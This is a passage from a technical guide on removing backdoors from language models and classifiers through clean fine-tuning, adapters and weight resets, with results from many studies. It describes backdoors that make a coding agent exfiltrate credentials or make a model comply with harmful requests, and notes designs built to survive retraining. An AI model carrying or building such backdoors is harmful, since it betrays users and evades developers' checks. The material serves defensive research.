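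   η(t) = η_base + (η_peak − η_base)(1 − |2t/T − 1|)

   which reaches the peak halfway through. If the test backdoors survive, raise the peak by half in a fresh run, and stop if the loss diverges.

2. Plan four cycles of 200 steps, then two smaller ones with a peak of 3e-5. The learning rates sum to 0.044 over the large cycles and 0.008 over the small ones. Mix varied replay data into every batch, starting at about a quarter. Keep Adam's running averages from one cycle to the next, since Ibrahim and colleagues saw the loss jump when they reset them.

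3. Save a checkpoint at every low point, after holding the rate at the base for about 50 steps so that the model can settle. Measurements near a peak are misleading in both directions, because capabilities may still recover and the backdoor may still return. The loss at the peak is useful only as a warning of instability.

4. At each low point, take the same measurements as in the sweep. Compare low points only with one another and with the original model. If a task that the clean data do not cover gets worse from one low point to the next, the cycles are doing damage that the low-rate phases do not repair. Stop there, and either add data for that task or lower the peak.

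5. Do not accept the first low point at which the test backdoors are gone. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports runs in which a backdoor disappeared early in clean training and came back as the same training continued. The backdoors should stay gone at the next two low points and through the small cycles. Sha and colleagues also found that attackers could re-implant a backdoor in a cleaned classifier faster than in one that had never had it, so low attack success does not prove that every trace has gone.

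6. Run a control with a single rise and fall over 800 steps in place of the four large cycles, keeping everything else the same. Its peak and its sum of learning rates are identical, so any difference comes from the repetition. If the control removes the test backdoors just as well and keeps at least as much capability, use the single rise and fall, which is simpler and exposes the model to only one large peak.

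## Deciding how long to train and on how much data

A defender who has chosen a learning rate still has to decide when to stop. "Longer training" can mean more steps, more distinct examples, or more passes over the same examples. The three are connected:

steps = distinct examples × passes / batch size

With batches of 32, a run of 3,000 steps can make three passes over 32,000 examples or one pass over 96,000. At the same learning rate and schedule, both runs have the same sum of learning rates. They may still differ a lot in how much of a backdoor they remove, because a model soon fits examples that it sees repeatedly. The gradients then shrink, and the weights move less. (With Adam, the steps shrink less, but their directions are less consistent, so they partly cancel.) With new examples, the model continues to make errors that training can correct.

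Examples also vary in length, from a one-line film review to a coding session of thousands of tokens, so a training budget is better measured in tokens. The token count is the number of steps times the batch size times the average example length.

### New examples and repeated ones

The clearest early evidence comes from Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. Their attack makes BERT produce the same internal output for every text that contains a given trigger, so a classifier later built on BERT tends to put all those texts in one class. They planted nine triggers in one model and fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. They then counted how many copies of a trigger an attacker had to insert to change a review's classification, rather than measuring the attack success rate.

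For most triggers, this count hardly changed on the smaller datasets. It started to rise at about 128,000 reviews, by which point the model had badly forgotten some triggers, including "serendipity". At 512,000 reviews, the attack no longer worked.

Shen and colleagues also made 25 passes over a fixed set of reviews. The counts rose during the early passes and then mostly levelled off, without severe forgetting. With their standard set of 8,000 reviews, 25 passes would show the model 200,000 reviews, more than one pass over the set of 128,000. The comparison is rough, since the larger runs may also have made several passes, but it suggests that the number of distinct examples mattered more than the number of steps. Accuracy on clean reviews exceeded 94% after the first pass and barely changed afterwards, so it could not be used to track what was happening to the triggers.

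The content of the examples mattered too. One set of 8,000 reviews contained the word "the" 40,124 times, yet "the" still worked as a trigger with an average of 1.72 insertions. "Great" and "bad" were much rarer, but as triggers they needed 8.4 and 14.8 insertions. This is probably because a model has to learn what "great" and "bad" mean to classify reviews, but can ignore "the". Training on clean text that contains the trigger word may therefore do little to weaken the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only use varied data and hope that some of it makes the model relearn the relevant inputs.

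A similar difference between new and repeated data appears in much larger models. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, the backdoor made a coding agent upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server after it read a certain comment in the code. The clean fine-tuning ran for 3,000 steps in batches of eight, nearly five passes over 5,000 successful coding sessions. Afterward, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model.

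Another 3,100 steps on the same sessions lowered attack success only to 17%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 test cases. When the researchers continued training from a checkpoint near the end of that run, 800 more steps on the old sessions left attack success at 16%, while 3,100 steps on 4,871 new sessions lowered it to 2%.

The same number of steps removed 3 points on the old data and 15 on the new, so it is unlikely that the first run was simply too short. Novelty may not explain the whole difference, because the new sessions were failed attempts at coding tasks, while the old ones were successes. The study also did not establish that the agent kept its coding ability through the extra training.

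### How much training removed a backdoor

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, needed only about 500 steps. They backdoored GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, so that it called any film review containing a trigger word negative when a prompt asked for the review's sentiment. They then trained it on ordinary text, with these results:

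| Text used for removal | Attack success | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| BooksCorpus (books) | 6% | 87% |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 13% | 86% |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 37% | 73% |
| Model without a backdoor | 6% | 83% |

The drop in accuracy from 93% to 87% is a small loss, because the poisoning had also trained the model on clean reviews, which raised its accuracy from the original 83%. Training on the Wikipedia articles removed the least of the backdoor and reduced accuracy the most. A defender should therefore try more than one kind of text before concluding that training was too short.

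The number of steps needed seemed not to depend on how long the attacker had trained. This may be partly because the attack penalised large changes to the original weights, so that longer poisoning did not move the model much further. (The worked example below looks at the implanter's training length in a 70-billion-weight model.)

Souly and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, then trained it further on harmless instructions. Attack success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had used to plant the backdoor. At the study's usual batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 steps, six times as many as for GPT-Neo.

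The Pythia experiments used far more text. Each step processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,700 clean steps amounted to 3.6 billion tokens. The language-switching backdoor still faded slowly, so a large token count doesn't guarantee removal, especially at the low learning rates of late pretraining.

In one of these runs, an almost finished model was poisoned with five batches and then trained on clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps that remained. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, but the model quickly stopped switching language in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. A short period of clean training can therefore make a backdoor more precise, and harder to find by guessing, before weakening it much.

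Data that directly oppose the backdoor behaviour work much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions answered in English. After 250 steps, the model almost never switched to German in response to the trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30%. A defender using this method has to guess what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

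Some reports of very fast removal are less relevant to a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because the removal data contained it. A 2026 blog post that shares the title *Sleeper Agents* with Anthropic's paper removed a backdoor from models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights in one pass over 1,000 examples. But its removal data seem to have paired the trigger with harmless answers, which such a defender cannot do.

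### Backdoors that outlast later training

The further training that developers usually do after pretraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

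Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training, although one of these worked without a trigger and so was not a backdoor. The attack that produces gibberish worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data, about a million tokens, was poisoned. The attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests did not persist, possibly because the later training included refusals of such requests. These directly oppose the backdoor, much like the German questions answered in English.

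*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that such studies tested what chatbots write, not what agents do. The coding-agent study tested actions, although its attacker poisoned the model after pretraining. After the clean fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for resolving software issues. Over 150 steps, attack success went from 8% to 7% in the 3-billion-weight model, stayed at 20% in the 7-billion one and went from 7% to 8% in the 30-billion one. When they placed the trigger as early as possible in a session, attack success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%.

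This is not very surprising, because the reinforcement learning used a peak learning rate of 5e-7, a hundredth of the fine-tuning rate, and ran for a twentieth as many steps. Even if each step included several weight updates, the sum of the learning rates over all updates was hundreds of times smaller than in fine-tuning. A defender shouldn't count a run like this towards the training needed to remove a backdoor, though the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning always preserves backdoors.

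*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested two successive rounds of fine-tuning on three small models. The backdoors made the models refuse to answer when a film review contained the trigger. The first round used clean film reviews, and the second used programming and mathematics problems mixed with some clean reviews. The table shows attack success (%) at release and after each round.

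| Backdoor | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100 → 70 → under 30 | 87 → 4 → 2 | 46 → 0 → 0 |
| Trigger optimised for initial success | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 77 → 29 | 100 → 4 → 17 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69 → 48 → 51 | 49 → 53 → 55 | 53 → 54 → 52 |
| Built to last | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

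After the first round, the simplest backdoor worked between 0% and 4% of the time in the two larger models, though in one of them it had worked only 46% of the time at first. In the smallest model it still worked 70% of the time. The directly edited backdoors worked between 49% and 69% of the time at release. Their success rate hardly fell in the two larger models, but in the smallest it dropped from 69% to 48% in the first round.

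Some attackers build backdoors to last, and those in the bottom row survived both rounds almost intact. The coding-agent study also built a more durable version of its backdoor, which kept 74% attack success in the 7-billion-weight model after the same 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. A training length that removes ordinary backdoors may therefore do very little against those built to last.

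The second round also tested replay. Without the film reviews, the durable backdoor's attack success rate in the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. With the reviews replayed, the figures were 100% and 88%. Replaying data from the task that a backdoor targets can therefore preserve the backdoor, even when the data contain no trigger.

### Why attack success can stay flat and then collapse

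Attack success can stay near 100% for much of a run and then fall within a few hundred steps, partly because of how people measure it. If the model always writes its most probable next token, the attack works as long as the attacker's token scores even slightly higher than the best alternative. Clean training can reduce the margin between these two scores for a long time before any output changes.

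Suppose the margins on triggered prompts are initially normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1.5, and every 100 clean steps lower them all by 1. Attack success is the share of prompts with a positive margin. When the mean margin is μ, this share is Φ(μ/1.5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If only the two competing tokens count, the backdoor loss on a prompt with the mean margin is log(1 + e^−μ).

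| Clean steps | Mean margin | Backdoor loss | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.00005 | 100% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.007 | nearly 100% |
| 800 | 2 | 0.13 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1,200 | −2 | 2.1 | 9% |
| 1,500 | −5 | 5.0 | under 0.1% |

After 500 steps, training has already halved the margin, even though it appears to have achieved nothing. The backdoor loss has risen about 150-fold by then, so it gives a much earlier sign of progress. A defender can measure this loss on test backdoors.

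Curvature may add to the effect. Where the curvature term dominates, the damage grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so the first steps do the least damage.

Only some backdoors fade this way. In the BERT experiment, attack success stayed mostly flat up to large datasets, but the Pythia backdoor declined gradually, and attack success in the coding agents fluctuated as it fell. A wide spread of margins would produce a gradual decline. With a standard deviation of 10 in the example above, attack success would start at 84%, then fall to 69% after 500 steps and 50% after 1,000. The decline can also slow because the model has fitted its data or the learning rate has fallen.

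Extrapolating an early curve can therefore mislead in both directions. A defender who sees a flat curve may give up just before the backdoor collapses, while one who extends a logarithmic curve in a straight line may expect removal far too soon. Suppose attack success falls from 100% at step 10 to 80% at step 100. A straight line through these points reaches zero before step 500, but a logarithmic decline would leave 60% at step 1,000 and 40% at step 10,000.

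The learning rate schedule can also make a curve flatten. When the learning rate declines linearly to zero, the last tenth of the steps contributes only 1% of the sum of the learning rates, so a plateau there is little evidence about whether more training at a useful rate would help.

You also can't predict one backdoor's curve from another's, even if both start at 100% attack success. When the researchers in the coding-agent study varied how strongly the model had learned the backdoor, as measured by its loss, attack success after the same clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% to 95%. In an earlier version of their main experiment, which divided the data differently, attack success after fine-tuning was 40% in the 7-billion-weight model and 49% in the 3-billion one, compared with 20% and 8% in the final version.

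### Setting a token budget

No study has tested a general rule for how many tokens it takes to remove a backdoor. For full-weight fine-tuning of a model with several billion weights, a reasonable first trial is one pass over 100,000 varied examples, the amount that worked for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With batches of 32 and an average of 500 tokens per example, this is about 3,100 steps and 50 million tokens. The trial should run on a copy of the model with several test backdoors planted in it, including, if possible, one designed to resist removal.

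After warm-up, the learning rate should stay constant during the trial, so that each checkpoint shows the effect of the amount of training, not of a falling rate. The defender should record both the backdoor loss and the attack success rate for every test backdoor. Repeating some tests with several copies of the trigger also helps, since three copies may still activate a backdoor that one copy no longer does.

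Suppose the slowest test backdoor disappears at step 1,500 and stays gone for the rest of the trial. Training for twice as long, 3,000 steps at the constant learning rate, leaves some margin for a backdoor that takes longer to remove. The factor of two is a judgement, and the defender may have to use a smaller one to stay within the limit on lost capability. The extra steps also give the defender a chance to notice a backdoor that returns, which a later section discusses.

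The final run will normally lower the learning rate at the end, so the planned training length has to allow for this. A linear decline from the first step would halve the sum of the learning rates and use up the whole margin. If the rate stays constant for the first 80% of the run and then declines to zero, about 3,300 steps give the intended sum. At the same batch size and average example length, a single pass then requires 107,000 examples, or about 53 million tokens.

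A defender with only 20,000 examples would need more than five passes for the same number of steps. That may be enough for a weak backdoor, but several signs suggest that further passes will achieve little:

- The loss on the training examples keeps falling while the loss on held-back clean examples stays level or rises.
- The weight-space distance has almost stopped growing, although the learning rate is still high.
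- The loss of the test backdoors has stopped rising.

The last sign is the most direct. A flat attack success rate is not enough by itself, because the margin may still be shrinking.

At that point, the defender can test whether new data would help. They train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on the old examples and one on new examples of the same kind, with the same learning rate and number of steps. A few hundred steps may be enough to see a difference in backdoor loss. Measuring a difference in attack success takes more test prompts. At an attack success rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.3 with 1,000, so a change like the one from 20% to 17% in the coding agents would be hard to distinguish from noise without the larger test.

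If the new examples work better than the old ones, the defender should use the remaining token budget on them. They should cover different subjects and formats from the old ones, and preferably include ordinary behaviour in situations an attacker might target, such as handling credentials or answering in another language. If the new examples do no better, and the test backdoors have stopped weakening on both sets, a larger token budget is unlikely to help. The defender then has to change the learning rate or the method.

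## Updating every weight or only a low-rank adapter

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many defenders will train only a LoRA adapter (the small matrices A and B), even though this usually removes less of the backdoor.

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared full-weight fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA) on five models. They planted backdoors by full-weight training on film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on SST-2, a different set of film-review sentences, without triggers. When the trigger was the rare word "mn", attack success in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model was 33.7% after full-weight fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA. MPT, a model of the same size, gave almost the same result. In Vicuna, even full-weight fine-tuning left attack success at 98.6%.

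Full-weight fine-tuning also removed the backdoor less effectively when the clean data resembled the attacker's. A sentence trigger in LLaMA still worked 14.2% of the time after full-weight fine-tuning, but 99.7% of the time if the attacker had used SST-2 itself for the poisoning. This is probably because the model already fitted those sentences, so the clean gradients were small.

### Why an adapter changes less

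LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so that training begins from the unchanged model. Let G be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to a layer's full weight matrix. The first step of plain gradient descent changes the layer by −ηG in full-weight fine-tuning, but through LoRA it changes the layer by

−ηs²GAᵀA

where s is the scaling factor on the adapter. Multiplying by AᵀA discards every part of the gradient outside the input directions that the rows of A span. With rank 64 in a layer 4,096 numbers across, those are 1.6% of all directions. Later steps change A too, so the adapter can turn towards more useful directions, but the total change never exceeds rank 64. Meanwhile the weights that carry the backdoor stay exactly as they were.

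Luong and Chen dispute the apparent explanation, assumed in most earlier work, that adapters fail to remove backdoors because their rank is low. They argue that an adapter doesn't have to overwrite the backdoor, because it can also raise the score of the correct answer until the trigger no longer determines the output. This requires an update that is strong enough and that favours the clean task without also responding to the trigger.

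### The threshold

Luong and Chen measure the strength of a matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that it can stretch an input vector of length 1. They analyse a linear classifier, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix to get a score for each class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the attacker's class, so a working backdoor makes it negative on triggered inputs. With the layer's weights written as W + sΔW, the margin is certain to be positive once s exceeds

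s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff)(σ_pre/σ_Δ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ_pre is the largest singular value of the original, poisoned weights W.
- σ_Δ is the largest singular value of the update ΔW before scaling.
- ρ_bd is how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's class on a triggered input, as a fraction of the most that weights of that strength could.
- ρ_eff is ρ_cl − ρ_tr. On the same scale, ρ_cl is the least by which the update favours the correct class on a clean input, and ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change this effect.

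The proof bounds the margin on a triggered input from below, up to a constant factor. The original weights contribute at least −ρ_bd σ_pre. The update contributes at least sρ_cl σ_Δ on the clean version of the input, and the trigger reduces this by at most sρ_tr σ_Δ. The margin is therefore at least sρ_eff σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre, which is positive when s > s*. If ρ_eff is zero or negative, the bound doesn't guarantee a positive margin however much the update is scaled up.

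Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.35 and ρ_tr is 0.10, and the original weights are 20 times as strong as the update. Then ρ_eff is 0.25 and s* = 0.5/0.25 × 20 = 40. In practice s = α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting the trainer chooses, so rank 16 with α = 16 gives s = 1. At that scale, the update is guaranteed to offset only a fortieth of the backdoor's effect.

These numbers are invented, but Luong and Chen did find that LoRA updates to BERT and RoBERTa were far weaker than the original weights in every layer they compared. They also argue that ρ_cl tends to be small because a poisoned model often does the clean task fairly well already. One backdoored BERT classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them, which left the adapter little to learn. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the poisoned LLaMA model scored 51% on SST-2 before fine-tuning,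 about the same as guessing, and its backdoor still survived LoRA completely.

The assumptions limit what a defender can do with the formula. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so a backdoor may disappear well below s*. The paper introduces ρ_bd as the backdoor's minimum strength, but the proof requires its full strength, so the guarantee covers all triggered inputs only if ρ_bd is the strength in the strongest case. The result also does not cover inputs that truly belong to the attacker's class, which a heavily scaled update could cause the model to misclassify.

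Generative models fit the assumptions even less well. They have many nonlinear layers and choose one token after another from a large vocabulary, so no single margin describes the attack. A classifier's clean data also involve the decision that the trigger distorts, whereas general chat data may have little to do with the behaviour an attacker planted. Without knowing the trigger, a defender can compute σ_pre/σ_Δ for each layer, which is useful for comparing runs, but can't compute the ρ values that depend on the trigger.

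### Making the update stronger

The simplest test of the theory is to train an ordinary adapter and then increase s without further training. When Luong and Chen did this with LLaMA on SST-2, attack success stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. But very large scales, such as s = 128, also reduced accuracy on clean reviews, because scaling amplifies the adapter's mistakes along with what it has usefully learned.

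Their modified method, RoRA (regularised low-rank adaptation), tries to lower the threshold so that less scaling is needed. It has three parts:

1. During training, dropout randomly masks part of the original weights' contribution, usually at a rate of 10%. The adapter then has to learn more of the clean task itself, which should raise ρ_cl.
2. A penalty, λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²), discourages the adapter from using the same directions as the original weights, where the backdoor may lie. U and V hold the singular directions of W, and λ is usually 10. This should lower ρ_tr. (It only makes sense for the leading directions, since the full set for a square matrix of full rank spans the whole space, and the penalty would then just shrink the adapter.)
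3. After training, RoRA rescales the update in the model's top three layers by σ_pre/σ_Δ, which makes it as strong as the original weights.

In the example above, the third part would set s to 20, half of what the threshold requires. To compensate, the first two parts would have to raise ρ_eff from 0.25 to more than 0.5.

The table shows attack success (%) for the rare-word trigger after full-weight fine-tuning, LoRA and RoRA, in that order.

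| Model | SST-2 (film reviews) | CR (product reviews) | CoLA (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6 / 99.7 / 7.5 | 43.2 / 92.6 / 2.7 | 99.6 / 100 / 4.9 |
| RoBERTa | 13.8 / 99.7 / 6.5 | 46.1 / 99.9 / 7.3 | 99.9 / 100 / 5.7 |
| LLaMA | 33.7 / 100 / 2.3 | 99.6 / 100 / 4.4 | 100 / 100 / 30.2 |

RoRA reduced accuracy only slightly. On SST-2, LLaMA classified 93.7% of clean reviews correctly after RoRA, compared with 95.9% after LoRA and 92.2% after full-weight fine-tuning. Sentence triggers were harder to remove, especially on CoLA, where they still worked 60.1% of the time in BERT and 74.9% in RoBERTa after RoRA.

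On CoLA, attack success was still at least 98% after full-weight fine-tuning, for both kinds of trigger in all three models. Some of that success may not come from the backdoor. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and the attacker's target class is "unacceptable", so an unpoisoned model might also give that label to a sentence with a stray "mn" in it. Neither paper reports how often an unpoisoned model does this.

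The comparison is also somewhat biased in RoRA's favor. Luong and Chen copied the full-weight and LoRA results from the earlier study by Zhao, Gan and colleagues, while their own figures are the best of several runs. A defender could not have known which run was best.

The dropout rate matters for the same reason. With 5% dropout instead of 10%, RoRA left LLaMA's attack success at 54.1%. With 30%, accuracy fell to 88.6% and attack success rose sharply again. Dropout also seems to account for most of the reduction in attack success. By itself, it cut LLaMA's attack success from 100% to 23.0% for the rare-word trigger and to 12.8% for the sentence trigger, whereas the penalty alone left it at 77.5% and 98.4%. Anyone trying RoRA should tune the dropout rate on backdoors planted for testing.

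### Learning rate, rank and adapter scaling

A low learning rate can make an update weak. Thinking Machines, an AI company, says in its *lora primer* that the right rate for LoRA is about ten times the rate for full-weight fine-tuning, and warns that people often keep the full-weight rate by mistake. Anyone who does this will underestimate how well LoRA removes backdoors. Of the adapter settings that Zhao, Gan and colleagues varied, only the learning rate had a marked effect on attack success. Luong and Chen tried learning rates of 2e-5, 2e-4 and 2e-3, but chose among them to make training converge rather than to remove the backdoor.

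The scaling factor s acts partly like a learning rate. Amazon Web Services documentation describes the effective learning rate as proportional to α/r and suggests setting α to twice the rank. With Adam, this proportionality roughly holds early in training, because the size of a step in B hardly depends on s, and the layer's weights move by s times that step. In plain gradient descent, the first step in the layer's weights grows with s², as the formula above shows.

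Raising the rank while keeping α fixed therefore also lowers the scale s. With α = 16, going from rank 8 to rank 64 gives the adapter eight times as many directions but cuts s from 2 to 0.25. If a higher rank removes no more of the backdoor in such a test, the smaller scale may be the reason.

Training with a large α differs from scaling up a finished adapter. Training with a larger scale s can end with a smaller ΔW, so the product of the two may not grow, and too large a scale can make training unstable. At rank 8, RoRA kept attack success in RoBERTa at around 10% or less for α between 16 and 64, but it was 69.2% at α = 128.

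High learning rates can also ruin a model trained through an adapter. Huang and colleagues used rank-16 adapters to plant backdoors in 8-billion-weight Qwen3 agents. One agent completed 65% of its ordinary tasks when trained at 3e-5 but only 4% at 1e-4. Another completed 73% at 1e-4 and none at 3e-4. The narrow training data probably made the damage worse, but the tenfold rule is clearly not safe to apply without checking. A LoRA sweep could run from 3e-5 to 3e-3 in steps of about threefold, with the same checks as the full-weight sweep.

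### Evidence from newer models

LoRA's weakness also appears in newer models and in tasks other than classification. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that after LoRA training on clean data, a rare-word trigger still worked at least 94% of the time in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. In Qwen2.5 models trained for other tasks, the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time for writing summaries and 90.1% for mathematical reasoning.

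The same study shows that an adapter can suppress these backdoors if it also learns from a clean model. The researchers fine-tuned a small, clean BERT model on the task, then trained an adapter on the large model to give the correct answers and match BERT's output probabilities and final internal features. On SST-2, this reduced attack success to between 2% and 11% for word and sentence triggers in all three large models tested, with little change in accuracy. For the sentence trigger in LLaMA 3, attack success was 99.9% after training on correct answers alone, 84.3% when the output probabilities were added, and 5.4% when the internal features were added instead.

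These results support Luong and Chen's claim that low rank isn't the main obstacle. They are less useful to someone cleaning a general-purpose model, who would need a clean teacher for everything the model does. Copying the internal features of a small classifier could also destroy many of the large model's other abilities.

The evidence from agents is more mixed. Huang and colleagues tested a defence that plants a second, known backdoor to try to displace the unknown one. It erased the original in 56 of the 100 cases where the second backdoor was successfully planted, and the choice between full-weight and LoRA training did not reliably predict when this happened. However, they used the same default learning rate, 3e-5, for both methods, and planting a new backdoor is different from clean fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, full-weight training did better than an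 adapter on one 8-billion-parameter model, but neither removed the backdoor.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) includes clean fine-tuning as a baseline, training on 100 examples for five epochs in batches of eight, or about 65 steps. Because this baseline continues to train the backdoored model's existing adapter, it does not test whether a new adapter can counteract a backdoor in frozen weights.

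### When an adapter is enough

If the backdoor arrived in a separate adapter, the defender can delete that adapter and needs no training at all. For a backdoor in the main weights, full-weight fine-tuning is the better default when the defender can afford it. A new adapter is still worth trying in some cases:

- The trigger may be a feature of the whole text. Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that triggers based on sentence structure worked only 17% to 25% of the time after ordinary LoRA training on film and product reviews. On news articles, though, they still worked at least 78% of the time.
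- The model may have one narrow task for which a clean teacher is available.
- The clean data may call for a large change in behaviour. Rank-64 adapters trained on pirate-style answers stopped the backdoor in several 70-billion-weight models, as the worked example describes.

The defender should plant the test backdoors with full-weight training and merge them into the frozen weights, since a backdoor in a trainable adapter would be too easy a test. If some backdoors still work after training at the best learning rate, the defender should multiply the finished adapter by 2, 4 and 8, which takes no further training, and measure the backdoor loss and the capabilities each time. If the test backdoors disappear only when the capabilities do, the adapter has probably not learned the right directions, and the defender should change the data or move to full-weight fine-tuning.

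A fair comparison of full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters uses each method's trade-off curve between backdoor removal and forgetting. Comparing them at equal step counts is not very informative, because a step moves the weights by a different amount in each method.

Even a successful adapter leaves the backdoored weights unchanged, so anyone who detaches it gets the backdoored model back. The defender should therefore merge the adapter into the weights before passing the model on, and then repeat the tests on the merged model.

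## Resetting layers and pushing the weights away from the backdoored model

Clean fine-tuning often leaves the weights close to where they started, because a backdoored model usually fits the clean data already. A higher learning rate can move the weights further, but other methods do so more directly. Some reinitialise part of the weights, using random values or values from a trusted earlier model, before training continues. Others change the training objective to reward distance from the backdoored weights. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers and BERT, so anyone cleaning a large generative model has to extrapolate.

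Wei, Liu and Zha, in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at what lies beyond the point where fine-tuning stops. They fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on clean images and then followed the straight line from the original weights θ_init through the fine-tuned weights θ_ft:

θ(t) = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init)

On the line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned weights, t = 0 is the backdoored model, t = 1 is the fine-tuned one, and t = 2 is a model that has moved twice as far in the same direction. For three of the four attacks (all but BadNets), the backdoor loss stayed flat from t = 0 to t = 1 while the clean loss fell. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success dropped, with little harm to the clean loss. Fine-tuning had stopped inside what Wei and colleagues call the backdoor region, the area around the original weights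 in which the trigger still works.

Their explanation is the curvature term from the one-step formula, applied to a whole run. If the backdoor gradient starts at zero, the backdoor loss at θ(t) exceeds its starting value by about

½t²(θ_ft − θ_init)′H(θ_ft − θ_init)

where H is the second-derivative matrix from that formula. Doubling t quadruples the damage. A defender can try this without any further training, by multiplying the change from a finished run by 1.5 or 2 and testing the result. It is the full-weight version of scaling up a finished adapter, and it has the same risk of amplifying the run's mistakes.

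### A new output layer

The last layer of an image classifier turns the network's internal features into one score per class. It is small and easy to relearn, and the backdoor has to pass through it, so it is an obvious part to replace. Early on, researchers testing the durability of watermarks replaced this layer as a removal attack.

Min and colleagues tried it on the lightly poisoned CIFAR-10 models that ordinary fine-tuning had mostly failed to clean. The figures below are averages over four attacks, each run at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

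| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Retrain only the old output layer | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tune everything | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| New random output layer, then train everything | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| New random output layer, frozen, then train the rest | 15.1% | 91.8% |

Freezing the new layer helped a lot. A new layer that can learn may adapt to the old features, including the backdoor, whereas a frozen random layer forces the features to change. Plots of the features support this. With 10% of the data poisoned, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, which a retrained output layer could easily reassign. With 1% poisoned, they were mixed in with ordinary images of the attacker's class, and no new output layer could separate them until the features changed.

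Feature Shift Tuning, the method that Min and colleagues built on this, trains everything but discourages the new output layer from resembling the old one. It starts with random output weights w and minimises

L_clean + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

where w_ori is the old output layer, L_clean is the loss on clean data and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ is large when the two layers point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. Without the constraint on length, training could lower the total indefinitely by making w longer.

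Feature Shift Tuning needs only 10 epochs and worked with as few as 50 clean images. On a 50-layer network, across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, it cut average attack success from 88.2% to 2.7%, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%. The two simple resets left average attack success at 34.9% with everything trainable and 14.3% with the new layer frozen. On a dataset of traffic signs, the backdoor gradually came back under both simple resets as training continued, but Feature Shift Tuning kept it down throughout.

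The penalty may matter less in larger pretrained networks. With a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, replacing the output layer and training all the weights left an average attack success rate of 0.4%, the same as Feature Shift Tuning. Both methods lowered accuracy by about 5 points. However, the model was a classifier with a hundred classes, and neither method has a published test on text generation.

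### Resetting selected neurons or layers

A defender who wants to reset weights deeper in the network has to choose which ones, without seeing the trigger. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* does this by deliberately ruining a copy of the model. It trains the copy to raise its loss on clean images, a process called unlearning, until accuracy is down to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Each neuron k then gets a score, the total change in its incoming weights:

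NWC_k = Σ_i |θ_ki(after) − θ_ki(before)|

Unlearning clean images can expose a backdoor even though those images don't contain the trigger. The neurons that changed most were largely the same ones that changed most when the researchers unlearned triggered images. The researchers suggest that backdoor neurons are unusually active, so any large change is likely to affect them. In one layer of a backdoored network, the highest average activation was 1.71, compared with 0.57 in a clean network.

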